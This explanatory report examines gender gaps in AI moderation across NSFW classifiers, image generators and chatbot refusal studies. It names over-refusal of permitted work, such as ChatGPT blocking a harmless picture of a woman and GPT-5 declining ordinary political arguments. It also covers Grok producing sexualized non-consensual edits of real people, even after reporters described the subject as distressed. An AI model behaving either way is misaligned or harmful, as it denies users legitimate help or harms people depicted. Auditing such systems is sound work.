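**Balanced training data.** The invented counts above show that two ways of balancing the data would both treat women and men alike but make opposite errors. Adding 10,000 harmless pictures of women would bring the odds for women to 1 to 14, the same as for men. The woman's beach photograph would then score 0.3 and pass, but her sexual picture would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and pass too. If the company instead added about 1,670 sexual pictures of men, it would catch more forbidden pictures of men but also block the man's beach photograph.

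A better approach is to train the classifier on examples that make the shortcut useless. OpenAI used a similar method for DALL·E 3's output classifier, which often missed pictures with only a small offensive area. It pasted parts of racy pictures into 100,000 harmless ones. It also made copies with a harmless patch in the same place, so that the classifier could not learn to flag every picture with a pasted patch. On 64 hard test pictures, the share caught rose from 48% to 64%, and to 78% when the classifier was also run on three sections of each picture. The false positive rate on another test set stayed at about 10%. Developers could use matched pictures of women and men in the same way, but OpenAI did not split its results by gender.

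Retraining can also fail on new material. Riccio and colleagues retrained their three classifiers on art nudes labeled safe and pornography labeled unsafe:

| Classifier | Censored contemporary art passed, before and after | Pornography caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3%, then 64.3% | 95.2%, then over 95% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1%, then 57.9% | 93.8%, then over 95% |
| Private Detector | 78.5%, then 57.9% | 74.5%, then over 95% |

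All three classifiers allowed more than 95% of the WikiArt nudes, which resembled the new training pictures. Only OpenNSFW2 improved on contemporary works that social media platforms had censored. Private Detector caught far more pornography but also blocked far more of these contemporary works.

**New labels.** Riccio and colleagues also tried a method that needs no retraining. They gave CLIP five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, and classified each picture by the phrases it matched most closely. This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, while the original NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught about 95%. Most of the pornography it missed showed women, so a method that passes more harmless pictures of women can also pass more pornographic ones.

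**Different thresholds.** In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 would let the woman's beach photograph through. It would also make the system miss more sexual pictures of men, because it would block a man's picture only on evidence at least 79 times as common in sexual pictures as in harmless ones, up from 33 times.

Separate thresholds for men and women could correct for the shortcut exactly, so that the same visible evidence led to the same decision. With thresholds of 0.7 for men and about 0.96 for women, the system would miss more pictures of women that should be blocked. With 0.7 for women and 0.2 for men, it would miss no more than before but would block more harmless pictures of men. Both options would require the system to infer everyone's gender, and neither would settle whether separate thresholds are fair.

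Paired tests before release let a developer compare versions of a classifier and reject one that treats women and men differently. Testing can be quick. OpenAI's caption count took a few minutes on its computers and revealed a skew that would not have shown up in a check of whether the filters removed explicit content. A classifier test needs matched pairs of forbidden pictures as well as harmless ones, because otherwise a version that blocks almost nothing will get the best result.

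## Do image generators apply the same rule to men and women?

Image generators don't always apply the same rule to men and women, and they can be either stricter or looser with images of women. ChatGPT blocked a harmless picture of a woman but drew the matching picture of a man, while the image tool Grok Imagine undressed women further than men. Users and journalists found both problems by trying a few prompts, which is too few to tell how often they happen.

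### ChatGPT and the "sexy woman"

The evidence for the ChatGPT case, from March 2025, is one user's post on X. According to NDTV's description of the screenshot, ChatGPT replied that it "couldn't generate that image because it goes against our policy" and offered to try something artistic or fantasy-themed. Altman answered, "That's a bug, should be allowed, will fix."

Altman's answer settles whether the policy allows the picture, which is often the hardest question in such a test. But he gave no failure rate, and the post doesn't include one either. A few more attempts would have helped. Suppose the user had sent each request four times, and ChatGPT had refused all four for a woman and drawn all four for a man. If gender made no difference, four refusals among eight requests would all fall on the same gender only about 3% of the time. Even that result would be evidence about only one prompt,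 on a tool that OpenAI was still rolling out.

ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence of why the request failed. It cited a policy that, according to Altman, allowed the picture. A chat model generates explanations as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. If a separate filter blocked the picture, the chat model may have received only a notice that the request had failed, and it would then be likely to cite policy. If the chat model itself declined, its explanation still may not match what in its training led to the refusal. A follow-up such as "Is it because she's a woman?" makes the explanation even less reliable, because the question suggests an answer.

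Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the same mismatch. In tests for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* (February 2026), Grok once declined to show a real person's body "without their explicit consent". But it produced sexualized images in 74 of the 98 attempts, even though the people in the reporters' scenarios had not agreed to the edits. Lack of consent therefore can't explain why Grok refused some requests and not others.

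*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article about news coverage of the chatbot, argues that a chatbot's statements about itself are not its company's account of events. Altman's reply did come from the company, but it did not explain the bug. A tester would have a better chance of finding the cause by repeating the request, changing one word at a time, and recording whether the refusal comes before or after the system starts drawing.

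### Grok Imagine's "spicy" setting

ChatGPT withheld a harmless picture of a woman. In August 2025, journalists found the opposite error in Grok Imagine, xAI's new tool for making pictures from text and turning them into short videos. Ticong (2025) reported in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, for the technology site eWeek, that the tool had four settings, Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. At first, only iPhone and iPad users with a $30 subscription could use it, but Musk said that it had generated more than 34 million images within two days.

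Three news outlets tested the "spicy" setting on famous people:

- Jess Weatherbed of The Verge entered a prompt about the singer Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival. The tool produced a topless video on the first attempt, although the prompt did not ask for nudity.
- Deadline asked for actors walking the red carpet. According to InsideHook's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities*, a video of Scarlett Johansson showed her underwear, and the tool made similar videos of four other actresses. Two male actors appeared shirtless.
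- Gizmodo tried women and men from public life and history. Ticong reports that the women were frequently topless or fully nude, while the men were only mildly undressed, even when the prompts were identical.

Deadline's test is useful because the subjects had the same job and the videos were made with the same setting. If the setting ignored gender, there would be only a 1 in 21 chance that the videos of all five actresses would be more revealing than those of both actors. Such a result would be modest evidence on its own, but Gizmodo's test of other people pointed in the same direction.

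According to a summary of Gizmodo's test on the blog KOCPC, nearly all the sexual videos of women showed nudity above the waist, while most of the men only took off their shirts. The men included Mark Zuckerberg, Barack Obama and George Washington. Washington and his wife Martha are close to a matched pair. He was shown bare-chested, and Ticong lists her among the women the tool showed in revealing or nude videos.

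The tool showed some women fully nude, including the late feminist writer Valerie Solanas, and the summaries of the test mention no fully nude man. In most of these videos, though, the setting arguably treated men and women alike, because it took off the same garment. Whether a bare-chested man and a topless woman count as equally exposed depends on the written rule. Amazon's label list, for example, puts an exposed female nipple in a more serious category than a male one.

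The published summaries don't give the number of videos Gizmodo made of each gender or how many failed for each. Grok Imagine blurred some videos and replaced others with a notice that the video had been reviewed, so it had a filter on finished videos. If the filter stopped mostly videos of women, the image model's tendency to undress women was stronger than the surviving videos suggest. If it stopped mostly videos of men, the filter may have created part of the difference between men and women.

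### The edited photographs of January 2026

The "spicy" videos were made from text prompts, but in late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to edit real photographs of women and children, for example by removing clothes or putting the person in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

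Three organisations estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualized:

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | About 65% |
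| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | More than half |

The Times's share corresponds to about 1.8 million images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that there were just over 3 million images in all, including more than 23,000 of children. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics found that most of the people in minimal clothing were women.

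Much of the difference between the Times's 1.8 million and the Center's 3 million may come from their methods, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of images of men and children. The Times deliberately estimated low. The Center counted anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, which would include some ordinary beach pictures. Chance can't explain the gap between 41% and 65%, because the Center's random sample of 20,000 gives its share a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points.

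All three counts are good evidence of harm on a huge scale, mostly to women. Like red-team results, though, they don't show whether Grok applied a looser rule to women, because women may have been the subject of most requests. Somebody would have to compare how often Grok fulfilled requests about women and about men, which requires also counting the requests it didn't fulfill. This may be feasible, since users made many of the requests in public.

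On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it said it had taken measures to stop the account from editing images of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

This wording protects men and women equally. Kapoor reports that the European Commission nevertheless described the measures as a ban on sexualized images of "women and children". A company that built its safeguards around the public complaints, which were mostly about women, could easily end up with a filter that protects men less well than its own rule requires. X didn't announce a stricter rule for images of women, and whether women's greater exposure to this abuse could justify one is a separate question.

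### Did the new limits protect only women?

Some news reports suggested that Grok still undressed men after it may have stopped undressing women without their consent. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) recounts how a male reporter at The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so in its app, on its website and through the chatbot interface on X. It put him in bikinis, fetish gear and sexual poses, and added genitals he had not requested. It rarely refused, though it sometimes blurred the result.

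ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text, where Grok is said only to have appeared to stop undressing women "in some cases". Engadget was right to put "maybe" in its headline, because a test on one man's photographs can show that Grok failed to protect him but not that it would have protected a woman.

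Other tests found that Grok's limits did not fully protect women either. Conger and colleagues report that by 22 January, Grok's public account on X was mostly ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, but it still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

To test Grok on both sexes, six male and three female Reuters reporters submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person was shy, had suffered abuse or would feel humiliated. In one case, a reporter asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a bikini and mentioned that she had not given permission. In another case, a reporter asked for a bikini picture of a self-conscious male colleague to share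 around the office as a joke. Grok produced both pictures. It kept producing pictures of the man after the reporter wrote that the colleague had been abused as a child, and again after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen the pictures and was crying.

The tests look less contradictory when sorted by the part of Grok that the testers used:

| Subject | Grok's public account on X | Grok's chatbot, app or website |
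|---|---|---|
| Women | Mostly ignored bikini requests but made leotards and one-piece swimsuits (Conger and colleagues) | Made a bikini picture without the woman's permission (Reuters) |
| Men | No result in these tests | Made bikini pictures (Reuters and The Verge) |

Grok failed for both men and women in the tests that covered both sexes. The impression that it protected only women comes from comparing the top left of this table with the bottom right. Those two results differ in product as well as gender, and the limits applied mainly to the public account.

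Reuters did not report its results separately for men and women, and its test was too small to detect anything but a large gap between them. If two thirds of the 98 requests concerned men, matching the share of men among the reporters, the gap would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The true gap would then have to be about 26 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

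The small number of attempts also makes it hard to judge whether Grok improved. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. Reuters could not tell whether the fall was due to changes to the model or policy, or to randomness. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The first round also began on the day X announced its restrictions, so some of those attempts may have come before the changes took effect.

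Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every prompt, whether the subject was a man or a woman. So a generator can refuse such edits for both sexes, although this doesn't show how many harmless edits the three also refuse.

The problem on X continued into April 2026. NewsX, an Indian news channel, reported that an NBC News review had found dozens of new sexualized images of real people that users had posted there within a month without the subjects' consent. A count of published images doesn't give a failure rate for either sex, for the same reason as in January.

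### Why an NSFW detector can't settle the question

Researchers use a detector because they can't check millions of images by hand. If it flags more of the generated pictures of women than of men, the difference could come from either the generator or the detector.

Here are invented results for 1,000 generated pictures of women and 1,000 of men:

| Explanation | Subject | Suggestive and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Total flagged |
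|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator sexualizes women | Women | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| | Men | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The detector over-flags women | Women | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| | Men | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The totals and the gap of 8 percentage points are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the generator causes the gap, its developer should change how it draws women, and loosening the detector would let the suggestive pictures through. If the detector causes the gap, retraining the generator would achieve little.

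*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* provides a real example of this problem. The study is about "algorithmic lookism", its term for AI systems favoring people who look attractive. The researchers generated 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Every prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman. Most prompts added a trait such as "happy", "unintelligent" or "trustworthy", and none mentioned clothes or bodies.

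Both versions drew women with more bare skin on the neck, shoulders and chest, regardless of the trait. An NSFW detector also flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The researchers presented this as support for their observations, but cautioned that such detectors may be biased.

The detector they used is probably NSFW-CNN, which wrongly flagged women's pictures several times as often as men's in Leu and colleagues' test. It would therefore probably flag women more often even if Stable Diffusion dressed men and women identically.

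The generator probably contributes too, since the researchers noticed the bare skin by looking at the pictures, without relying on the detector. But they did not count how often this happened and could not say how much of the gap in flags came from the generator.

The study's own material would allow a simple check. For other parts of the analysis, the researchers had cropped every picture to the face, which removed clothing and background. They ran the NSFW detector only on the uncropped pictures. If they also ran it on the crops and it still flagged more women, bare shoulders could not be the reason. The detector would have to be reacting to something in the faces, such as makeup or apparent youth. (Version 3.5 tended to draw younger-looking people than version 2.1 did.)

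To measure how much of the difference between men and women comes from the generator, people would have to rate a random sample of the pictures for a feature they can judge fairly reliably, such as bare shoulders. The sample should include pictures the detector did not flag, because otherwise the detector's errors would affect which pictures people rate.

The same problem affects estimates of the harm that Grok caused. The Times used one model to find images of women and a second to judge whether an image was sexual. The second was probably OpenAI's moderation model, because the article links to its guide. If this model rates women's pictures as more sexual than they are, the count of 1.8 million includes some harmless images. The journalists checked a selection by hand, which reduces this risk.

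### A report of blocked affection between men

All the tests so far concern pictures of one person at a time. In *Gender-Based Filtering in Image Generation*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an anonymous ChatGPT user describes a difference that such tests would miss. The user asked for pictures of couples and reports these results:

- For a man and a woman, ChatGPT drew both hugs and kisses.
- For two women, it drew hugs. It drew kisses inconsistently, but mostly allowed them.
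- For two men, it repeatedly blocked or distorted the scenes, even with the same poses, outfits and expressions.

The post contains no counts, prompts or pictures, so it can't establish the user's conclusion that the filter reacts only to the combination of genders, though someone could test it. Without the prompts, nobody can check whether the wording was the same for all three kinds of couple. Asking for "two men kissing" or "a gay couple kissing" could produce different results, since Hartmann and colleagues found that the word "gay" alone can raise a text filter's score.

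The reported order doesn't fit a system that is stricter only with men, because the man and woman should then have fared worse than the two women. It also doesn't fit one that is stricter only with same-sex couples, since the two women should then have fared as badly as the two men. If the report is accurate, the system may be reacting both to same-sex couples and to men.

A proper test would need all three kinds of couple in each scene. An auditor could write 100 scenes, half with a hug and half with a kiss, and send each version several times in random order. The auditor could then compare the three block rates with Cochran's Q test. The auditor should also record silent alterations, such as moving the two men apart or turning one of them into a woman. The user's word "distorted" may refer to such a change.

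## Do chatbots refuse harmful text about one gender more than another?

When tests change only the group named in a request, most chatbots refuse to write hostile text about transgender people more often than about men or women. The evidence comparing women with men is more limited. It mostly suggests that women get somewhat more protection, but the clearest figures come from a January 2023 test of a text filter. Refusing such requests is usually right, so a lower refusal rate means a group is less protected.

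### The same hostile request about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy started from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmless and harmful prompts that is 87% synthetic. They picked short harmful requests that could target anyone and replaced the target with a blank. One template is a request for a dialogue in which the characters belittle a group, and another is a request for a joke that mocks it. They filled the blank in each of 800 templates with each of 41 groups, which produced 32,800 prompts. Five of the groups were genders (men, women, non-binary people, transgender men and transgender women), and the rest were nationalities, religions and sexual orientations.

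Khorramrouz and Levy sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with its adjustable filters at two settings. All three models date from 2024, although the preprint appeared in October 2025 and the final version in July 2026. The researchers classified each response as a refusal, compliance, or a partial refusal, in which the model wrote the hostile text but added a disclaimer or ethical caveat.

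Of the five genders, men and women had the highest compliance rates in every model, and transgender men and transgender women had the lowest in Llama and in Gemini at both settings. The differences between genders were not statistically significant for GPT-4o. The main text gives a p-value of 0.087 for GPT-4o, but the appendix gives 0.209, and only the appendix's value fits the test statistic printed next to it.

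The appendix also has enough data to calculate how often each model refused a template for all five genders, and how strongly gender was linked to the type of response. Cramér's V measures this link on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link).

| Model | Templates refused for all five genders | Link between gender and response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 644 of 800 (81%) | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 494 (62%) | 0.19 |
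| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters on | 515 (64%) | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 301 (38%) | 0.33 |

GPT-4o refused four in five templates whatever the gender, which left little room for a gender gap. It was less strict about sexual orientation, refusing only 407 templates for all five orientations, and it complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. An even refusal rate also shows little about what the model would have written if it hadn't refused. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Silenced Biases* that counting refusals as evidence of fairness can create a false sense of fairness.

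None of this establishes a difference between men and women. Khorramrouz and Levy charted a separate rate for each gender but ran their significance tests on all five together, so the significant results could come entirely from the transgender groups.

They used half of the templates to ask for hostile text about combined groups, such as American men or Mexican women. When they combined men with another group for which the models seldom refused, the refusal rate matched the lower of the two groups' separate rates. When they did the same with women, it matched the higher one. So mentioning women may make a model more likely to refuse than mentioning men does, but the effect is probably small because both separate rates were low.

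When the researchers combined men or women with a nationality or religion for which the models often refused, the refusal rate usually fell between the rate for the gender alone and the rate for the nationality or religion alone. Mexican women were an exception. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the marginalisation of women in Mexico, but with 24 combinations, one exception could also be chance.

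### Longer refusals for men

Khorramrouz and Levy also measured the length of refusals. They used only templates that a model had refused for every group, so they were comparing refusals of the same request. On average, the models wrote longer refusals when the target was men than when it was any other gender.

A longer refusal could contain an explanation, a lecture, an offer of something harmless or part of the requested text. Some of these are much more useful to the user than others, but a count of tokens (the word fragments that models process) can't distinguish between them. Khorramrouz and Levy left analyzing the wording for later work.

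The average length of a refusal also depends on how often a model uses a stock reply. GPT-4o's most common refusal is a single sentence of about ten tokens, but its refusals averaged 111 tokens for gender, compared with 20 for nationality and 28 for religion, so it must have used the stock sentence much less often when the target was a gender. The longer average for men could have the same cause, if the model refused requests about transgender people in one line and discussed requests about men at more length. That would be a difference in how the model refused, since it refused all of these requests.

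Some of the longer responses may have been wrongly counted as full refusals. The researchers first searched for stock refusal phrases and labeled every response that contained one a full refusal, which classified about 72% of the responses. This method would count a response as a full refusal even if it opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then supplied a milder version of the joke. If this happened more often for men, the study would overstate how well the models protected them. Reading a few hundred of the longest refusals would show whether it did.

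### How far to trust the labels

After the keyword search, each model labeled the rest of its own responses. Two graduate students then labeled a random sample of 500 by hand. The study reports the agreement as an F1 score, which combines two shares:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of the responses given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of those deserving the label that received it. The average F1 was 98.4% for refusals, but only 53.5% for compliance and 55.9% for partial refusals. (The appendix lists the scores for each student, and these average 55.3% and 54.1%.)

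From the published scores, one can reconstruct the counts behind them:

| Label | Automatic labels | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 433 | 421 | 427 |
| Partial refusal | 48 | 25 | 27 |
| Compliance | 19 | 54 | 46 |

The automatic labels were nearly right about refusals, but they missed more than half of the cases in which a model simply wrote the hostile text, mislabeling most of those as partial refusals. According to Khorramrouz and Levy, the labeling models tended to mark parts of a compliant answer as elements of refusal where people did not.

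The findings about refusal rates are therefore reliable, including the high rates for transgender people. The findings about compliance rates are less reliable, and so are the significance tests and the links in the first table, because those use all three labels. The comparison between models is also less reliable because each model judged its own answers. Llama complied about twice as often as the others, but part of that difference could come from the judging. A simple fix would be to merge compliance and partial refusal into one category, since both give the user the hostile text and mistaking one for the other accounts for roughly two thirds of the labeling errors.

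The check can't rule out errors that differ by gender, because a random sample of 500 responses spread over 41 groups contains only about 12 about women and 12 about men.

### Filters that score insults

A text filter gives a score even when a chatbot would refuse, so it can reveal smaller differences. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, tested OpenAI's moderation service as it was in January 2023. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to produce 6,764 sentences, and used the same sentences for each of 78 groups.

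The service gave sentences about women higher hate scores on average than the same sentences about men. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect, and gender accounted for 7.8% of the variation in the scores. Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the choice of words probably doesn't explain the gap.

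Rozado concluded that the service mostly protected groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged. He acknowledged that elderly people, poor people and people with little education were exceptions and received little protection. OpenAI's current definition of hate covers gender without favoring either sex, so a gap this large is hard to justify by the written rule alone. Whether the same insult harms men and women equally is a separate question.

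The test also doesn't show which error the service made. Some negative adjectives are much milder than others. The service is over-blocking if it flags a sentence calling women boring when the policy allows such sentences, and under-protecting if it passes a sentence calling men subhuman when the policy forbids them. Someone would have to label the sentences against the policy to find out how much of each occurred.

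In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran a much larger test on seven newer systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. For each of 125 groups, they built 7,668 hateful sentences by combining a quantifier ("all" or "some"), a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to action. The systems scored the same sentences very differently. Mistral's service averaged 0.943 out of 1, while Google's Perspective API averaged 0.514.

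Gender groups scored 0.769 on average, close to the 0.786 for race and well above the 0.557 for levels of education. This average can't be used to compare men with women. The nine gender groups are the neutral terms "men", "women" and "transgender people", three slurs for women and three slurs for transgender people, with no slurs for men. Comparing only the neutral terms, system by system, would update Rozado's test.

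Fasching and Lelkes also found that unequal treatment can arise when a general-purpose chatbot turns a score into a verdict. They asked these chatbots for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed from "no" to "yes" varied with the group, so the same score could lead to a flag for one group and not for another. Each of the two dedicated services applied a fixed threshold to every group (about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral), so any unequal treatment by these services has to come from the scores.

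These tests use crude sentences, and real hostility is often more polite. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) found that Perspective API recognised explicit misogyny on Twitter but missed implicit misogyny, such as a calm message thanking the actress Amber Heard for proving that people will never take male victims seriously. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) found that models good at detecting harmful language in general were not always good at detecting misogyny. Models built for safety did much better. A filter may therefore score crude insults about women higher than those about men and still miss much of the hostility that women receive. Neither study compares misogyny with hostility towards men.

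Filters also make the opposite error, and here both sexes are affected. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services on text that should pass, including descriptions of films and television shows. For each group they calculated:

*speech suppression = false positive rate for text about the group ÷ false positive rate for all text*

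A value above 1 means that the services wrongly flag text about the group more often than text in general. Overall, the value was above 1 for seven of the nine groups tested, including women and men, but not for straight people or Christians. The texts about women and men were not matched, so a difference between their values could reflect different plots. A war film, for example, is likely to have more men.

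Two further studies suggest that the direction of any gap depends on the subject matter. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked chatbots in German whether they agreed with sexist statements. Agreement was low overall but higher for statements about men, and the researchers suggest that developers may have concentrated on historically disadvantaged groups. The study measured agreement, not refusal, but its result fits Rozado's. Balestri (2024), in *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, tested sexual content and nudity and found stricter treatment of female-specific content. This strictness can block more of what users want to write or draw.

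### Arguments for a female or male audience

In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) incidentally found a large gap between women and men in newer chatbots while studying whether chatbots persuade women and men differently. They asked 13 models for 150 short political arguments, such as one for lowering the voting age to 16, once for a female audience and once for a male audience. They also asked for 150 personal messages, such as one persuading a female or male coworker to swap shifts.

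No model refused a personal message. Ten of the models refused at most 1.3% of the political arguments for either audience. The other three, all from August 2025, refused many:

| Model | Refused for a female audience | Refused for a male audience | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% | 6 |

Pauli and colleagues did not test these gaps for significance. They also did not report how many pairs had only one version refused, which is needed for McNemar's test, but GPT-5's totals are enough to calculate the least favorable split. GPT-5 refused 127 of the 150 female versions and 104 of the male ones. It accepted only 23 female versions, so it refused the male version alone in at most 23 pairs. In that case, it refused the female version alone in 46 pairs, and the test gives (46 − 23)² ÷ 69 = 7.7,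 or a p-value of about 0.006. Requests for and against the same policy may get similar treatment, which would weaken the evidence a little. For GPT-5 mini and Claude, the least favorable splits give p-values of 0.15 and 0.43, so chance could explain those gaps.

The requests specified the audience's gender, and most of the arguments were about ordinary policy questions such as a carbon tax, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 protects women more than men from insults. The models wrote every personal message, so they may have been refusing political persuasion aimed at a demographic group. If so, GPT-5 refused it more often when the group was women. This may protect women from manipulation, but it also gives less help to a campaign that wants to reach them. Pauli and colleagues did not test the same requests with no audience specified, which would have shown how many refusals the mention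 of gender caused.

They found the refusals with a text search and checked the matches by hand for false alarms. To look for missed refusals, they read one set of arguments and one set of messages, both from Qwen models, which almost never refused. If GPT-5 declined some requests in wording the search didn't catch, the true rates are higher than the table shows.

When the models did answer, their texts also differed by audience. A second AI model compared the paired texts in 19 categories of persuasive language. Texts for women were warmer and more emotional, while texts for men were more direct and focused on achievement. When asked to argue against a carbon tax, Llama 3.3 wrote about single mothers and grocery prices for women, and about lost jobs in male-dominated industries for men.

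### Transgender people compared with women and men

Tests of both chatbots and filters found stricter treatment of text about transgender people than of text about women or men. Khorramrouz and Levy found that every model they tested except GPT-4o refused text about transgender men and women more often than text about the other three genders. In Rozado's ranking of 78 groups by average hate score, transgender people came 7th, women 21st and men 51st. The gap between transgender people and the other two groups appears in several models from different companies, but the gap between women and men is clear only in Rozado's test of one service.

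GPT-4o's even treatment of the five genders also had limits. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a transgender identity with a nationality or religion, models often refused much more than they did for the nationality or religion alone. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which refused some combinations more often than it refused requests about the transgender group by itself. When requests named only a gender, GPT-4o may have already refused so many that extra caution about transgender people could hardly show.

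A high refusal rate for hostile text is good protection only if the model doesn't also refuse harmless text. A model that reacts to the word "transgender" will refuse even a request for a friendly story about a transgender woman. Hartmann and colleagues found that text filters both miss hostile text about LGBTQIA+ people and block harmless text about them, and Proebsting and colleagues found that services tend to flag harmless LGBT content as sexual. Both studies group transgender people with gay, lesbian and bisexual people, so the rate of over-blocking for transgender people alone could be higher or lower. Khorramrouz and Levy's templates contain only harmful requests. Adding a harmless request to each template, such as a dialogue in which the characters welcome the group, would show how much of the extra caution about transgender people affects harmless text.

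## Does the gender of the person asking change what is refused?

Researchers have mostly found small gaps in refusal rates between women and men, of a few percentage points or less. The clearest gap was in a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. Some tests have found larger gaps for transgender and non-binary people. But most of these studies supply the gender artificially, and a result from one method may not hold for another.

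### Four ways a system can receive a gender

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The user states it | "I'm a woman", followed by the request |
| The user's name suggests it | "My name is Ashley" |
| The system remembers it | A note saved from an earlier chat, or a profile in the user's settings |
| Someone assigns it to the model | "You are a woman" |

Giving a model an identity to play doesn't show how it would treat a real user with that identity, because the person asking could be anyone. The model may also refuse in character. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, quote a case from earlier research in which a model playing a physically disabled person apologised for being unable to do mathematics. They gave seven models 162 identities in turn and found that refusal rates could differ dramatically even between identities that mean the same thing. In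 *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused to fill in a survey about abortion stigma for 8 to 10% of 627 invented people, in some cases because the person was a minor.

A user's name only hints at gender and also hints at age and ethnicity, while an explicit statement of gender contains a word that a filter may react to. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared two cues to race, stated identity and dialect. Among the stated identities, "White" led to the most outright refusals, which the researchers attributed to rigid keyword filters, and "Black" led to the most evasive replies. If gender words have a similar effect, a test that uses only names would miss it.

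When a ChatGPT user saves a profile under "custom instructions", OpenAI adds a message telling the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when it bears directly on the question. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of user names, published that message. OpenAI adds no such message when a user types "I'm a woman" into the chat.

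The same study shows that how ChatGPT receives a name can make a large difference, though in stereotyping rather than refusals. Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same names through custom instructions and through its memory feature, and measured how often the replies to female and male names differed in a harmful, stereotyped way. The rates were about twice as high with memory, but the tasks with the most stereotypes were largely the same for both methods.

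### Female users of GPT-3.5

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) began each conversation with a short biography, as if the user were introducing themselves, and then made a sensitive request. They tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, in June 2024. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each kind of user. Some requests were for "censored information", meaning content that OpenAI's terms restricted, and others were for left-wing or right-wing political arguments. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not.

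GPT-3.5 refused censored information to the female users significantly more often than to the male ones. It also refused them right-wing arguments more often. The study shows the refusal rates for women and men only in a chart, but its statistical tables contain enough to reconstruct the gaps. The total number of requests implies that the researchers sent each one ten times per biography. With 45 requests for censored information and ten biographies, there are 450 combinations, and the sum of squares for gender (a measure of how much of the variation it accounts for) is 12.8. The gap is then:

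*2 × √(12.8 ÷ 450) = 0.34 refusals in ten, or 3.4 percentage points*

| Requests | Gap between women and men | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Censored information | 3.4 points (p = 0.02) | 1.9 points (p = 0.18) |
| Right-wing arguments | 4.5 points (p = 0.01) | 32 points (p < 0.01) |
| Left-wing arguments | 2.1 points (p = 0.22) | 28 points (p < 0.01) |

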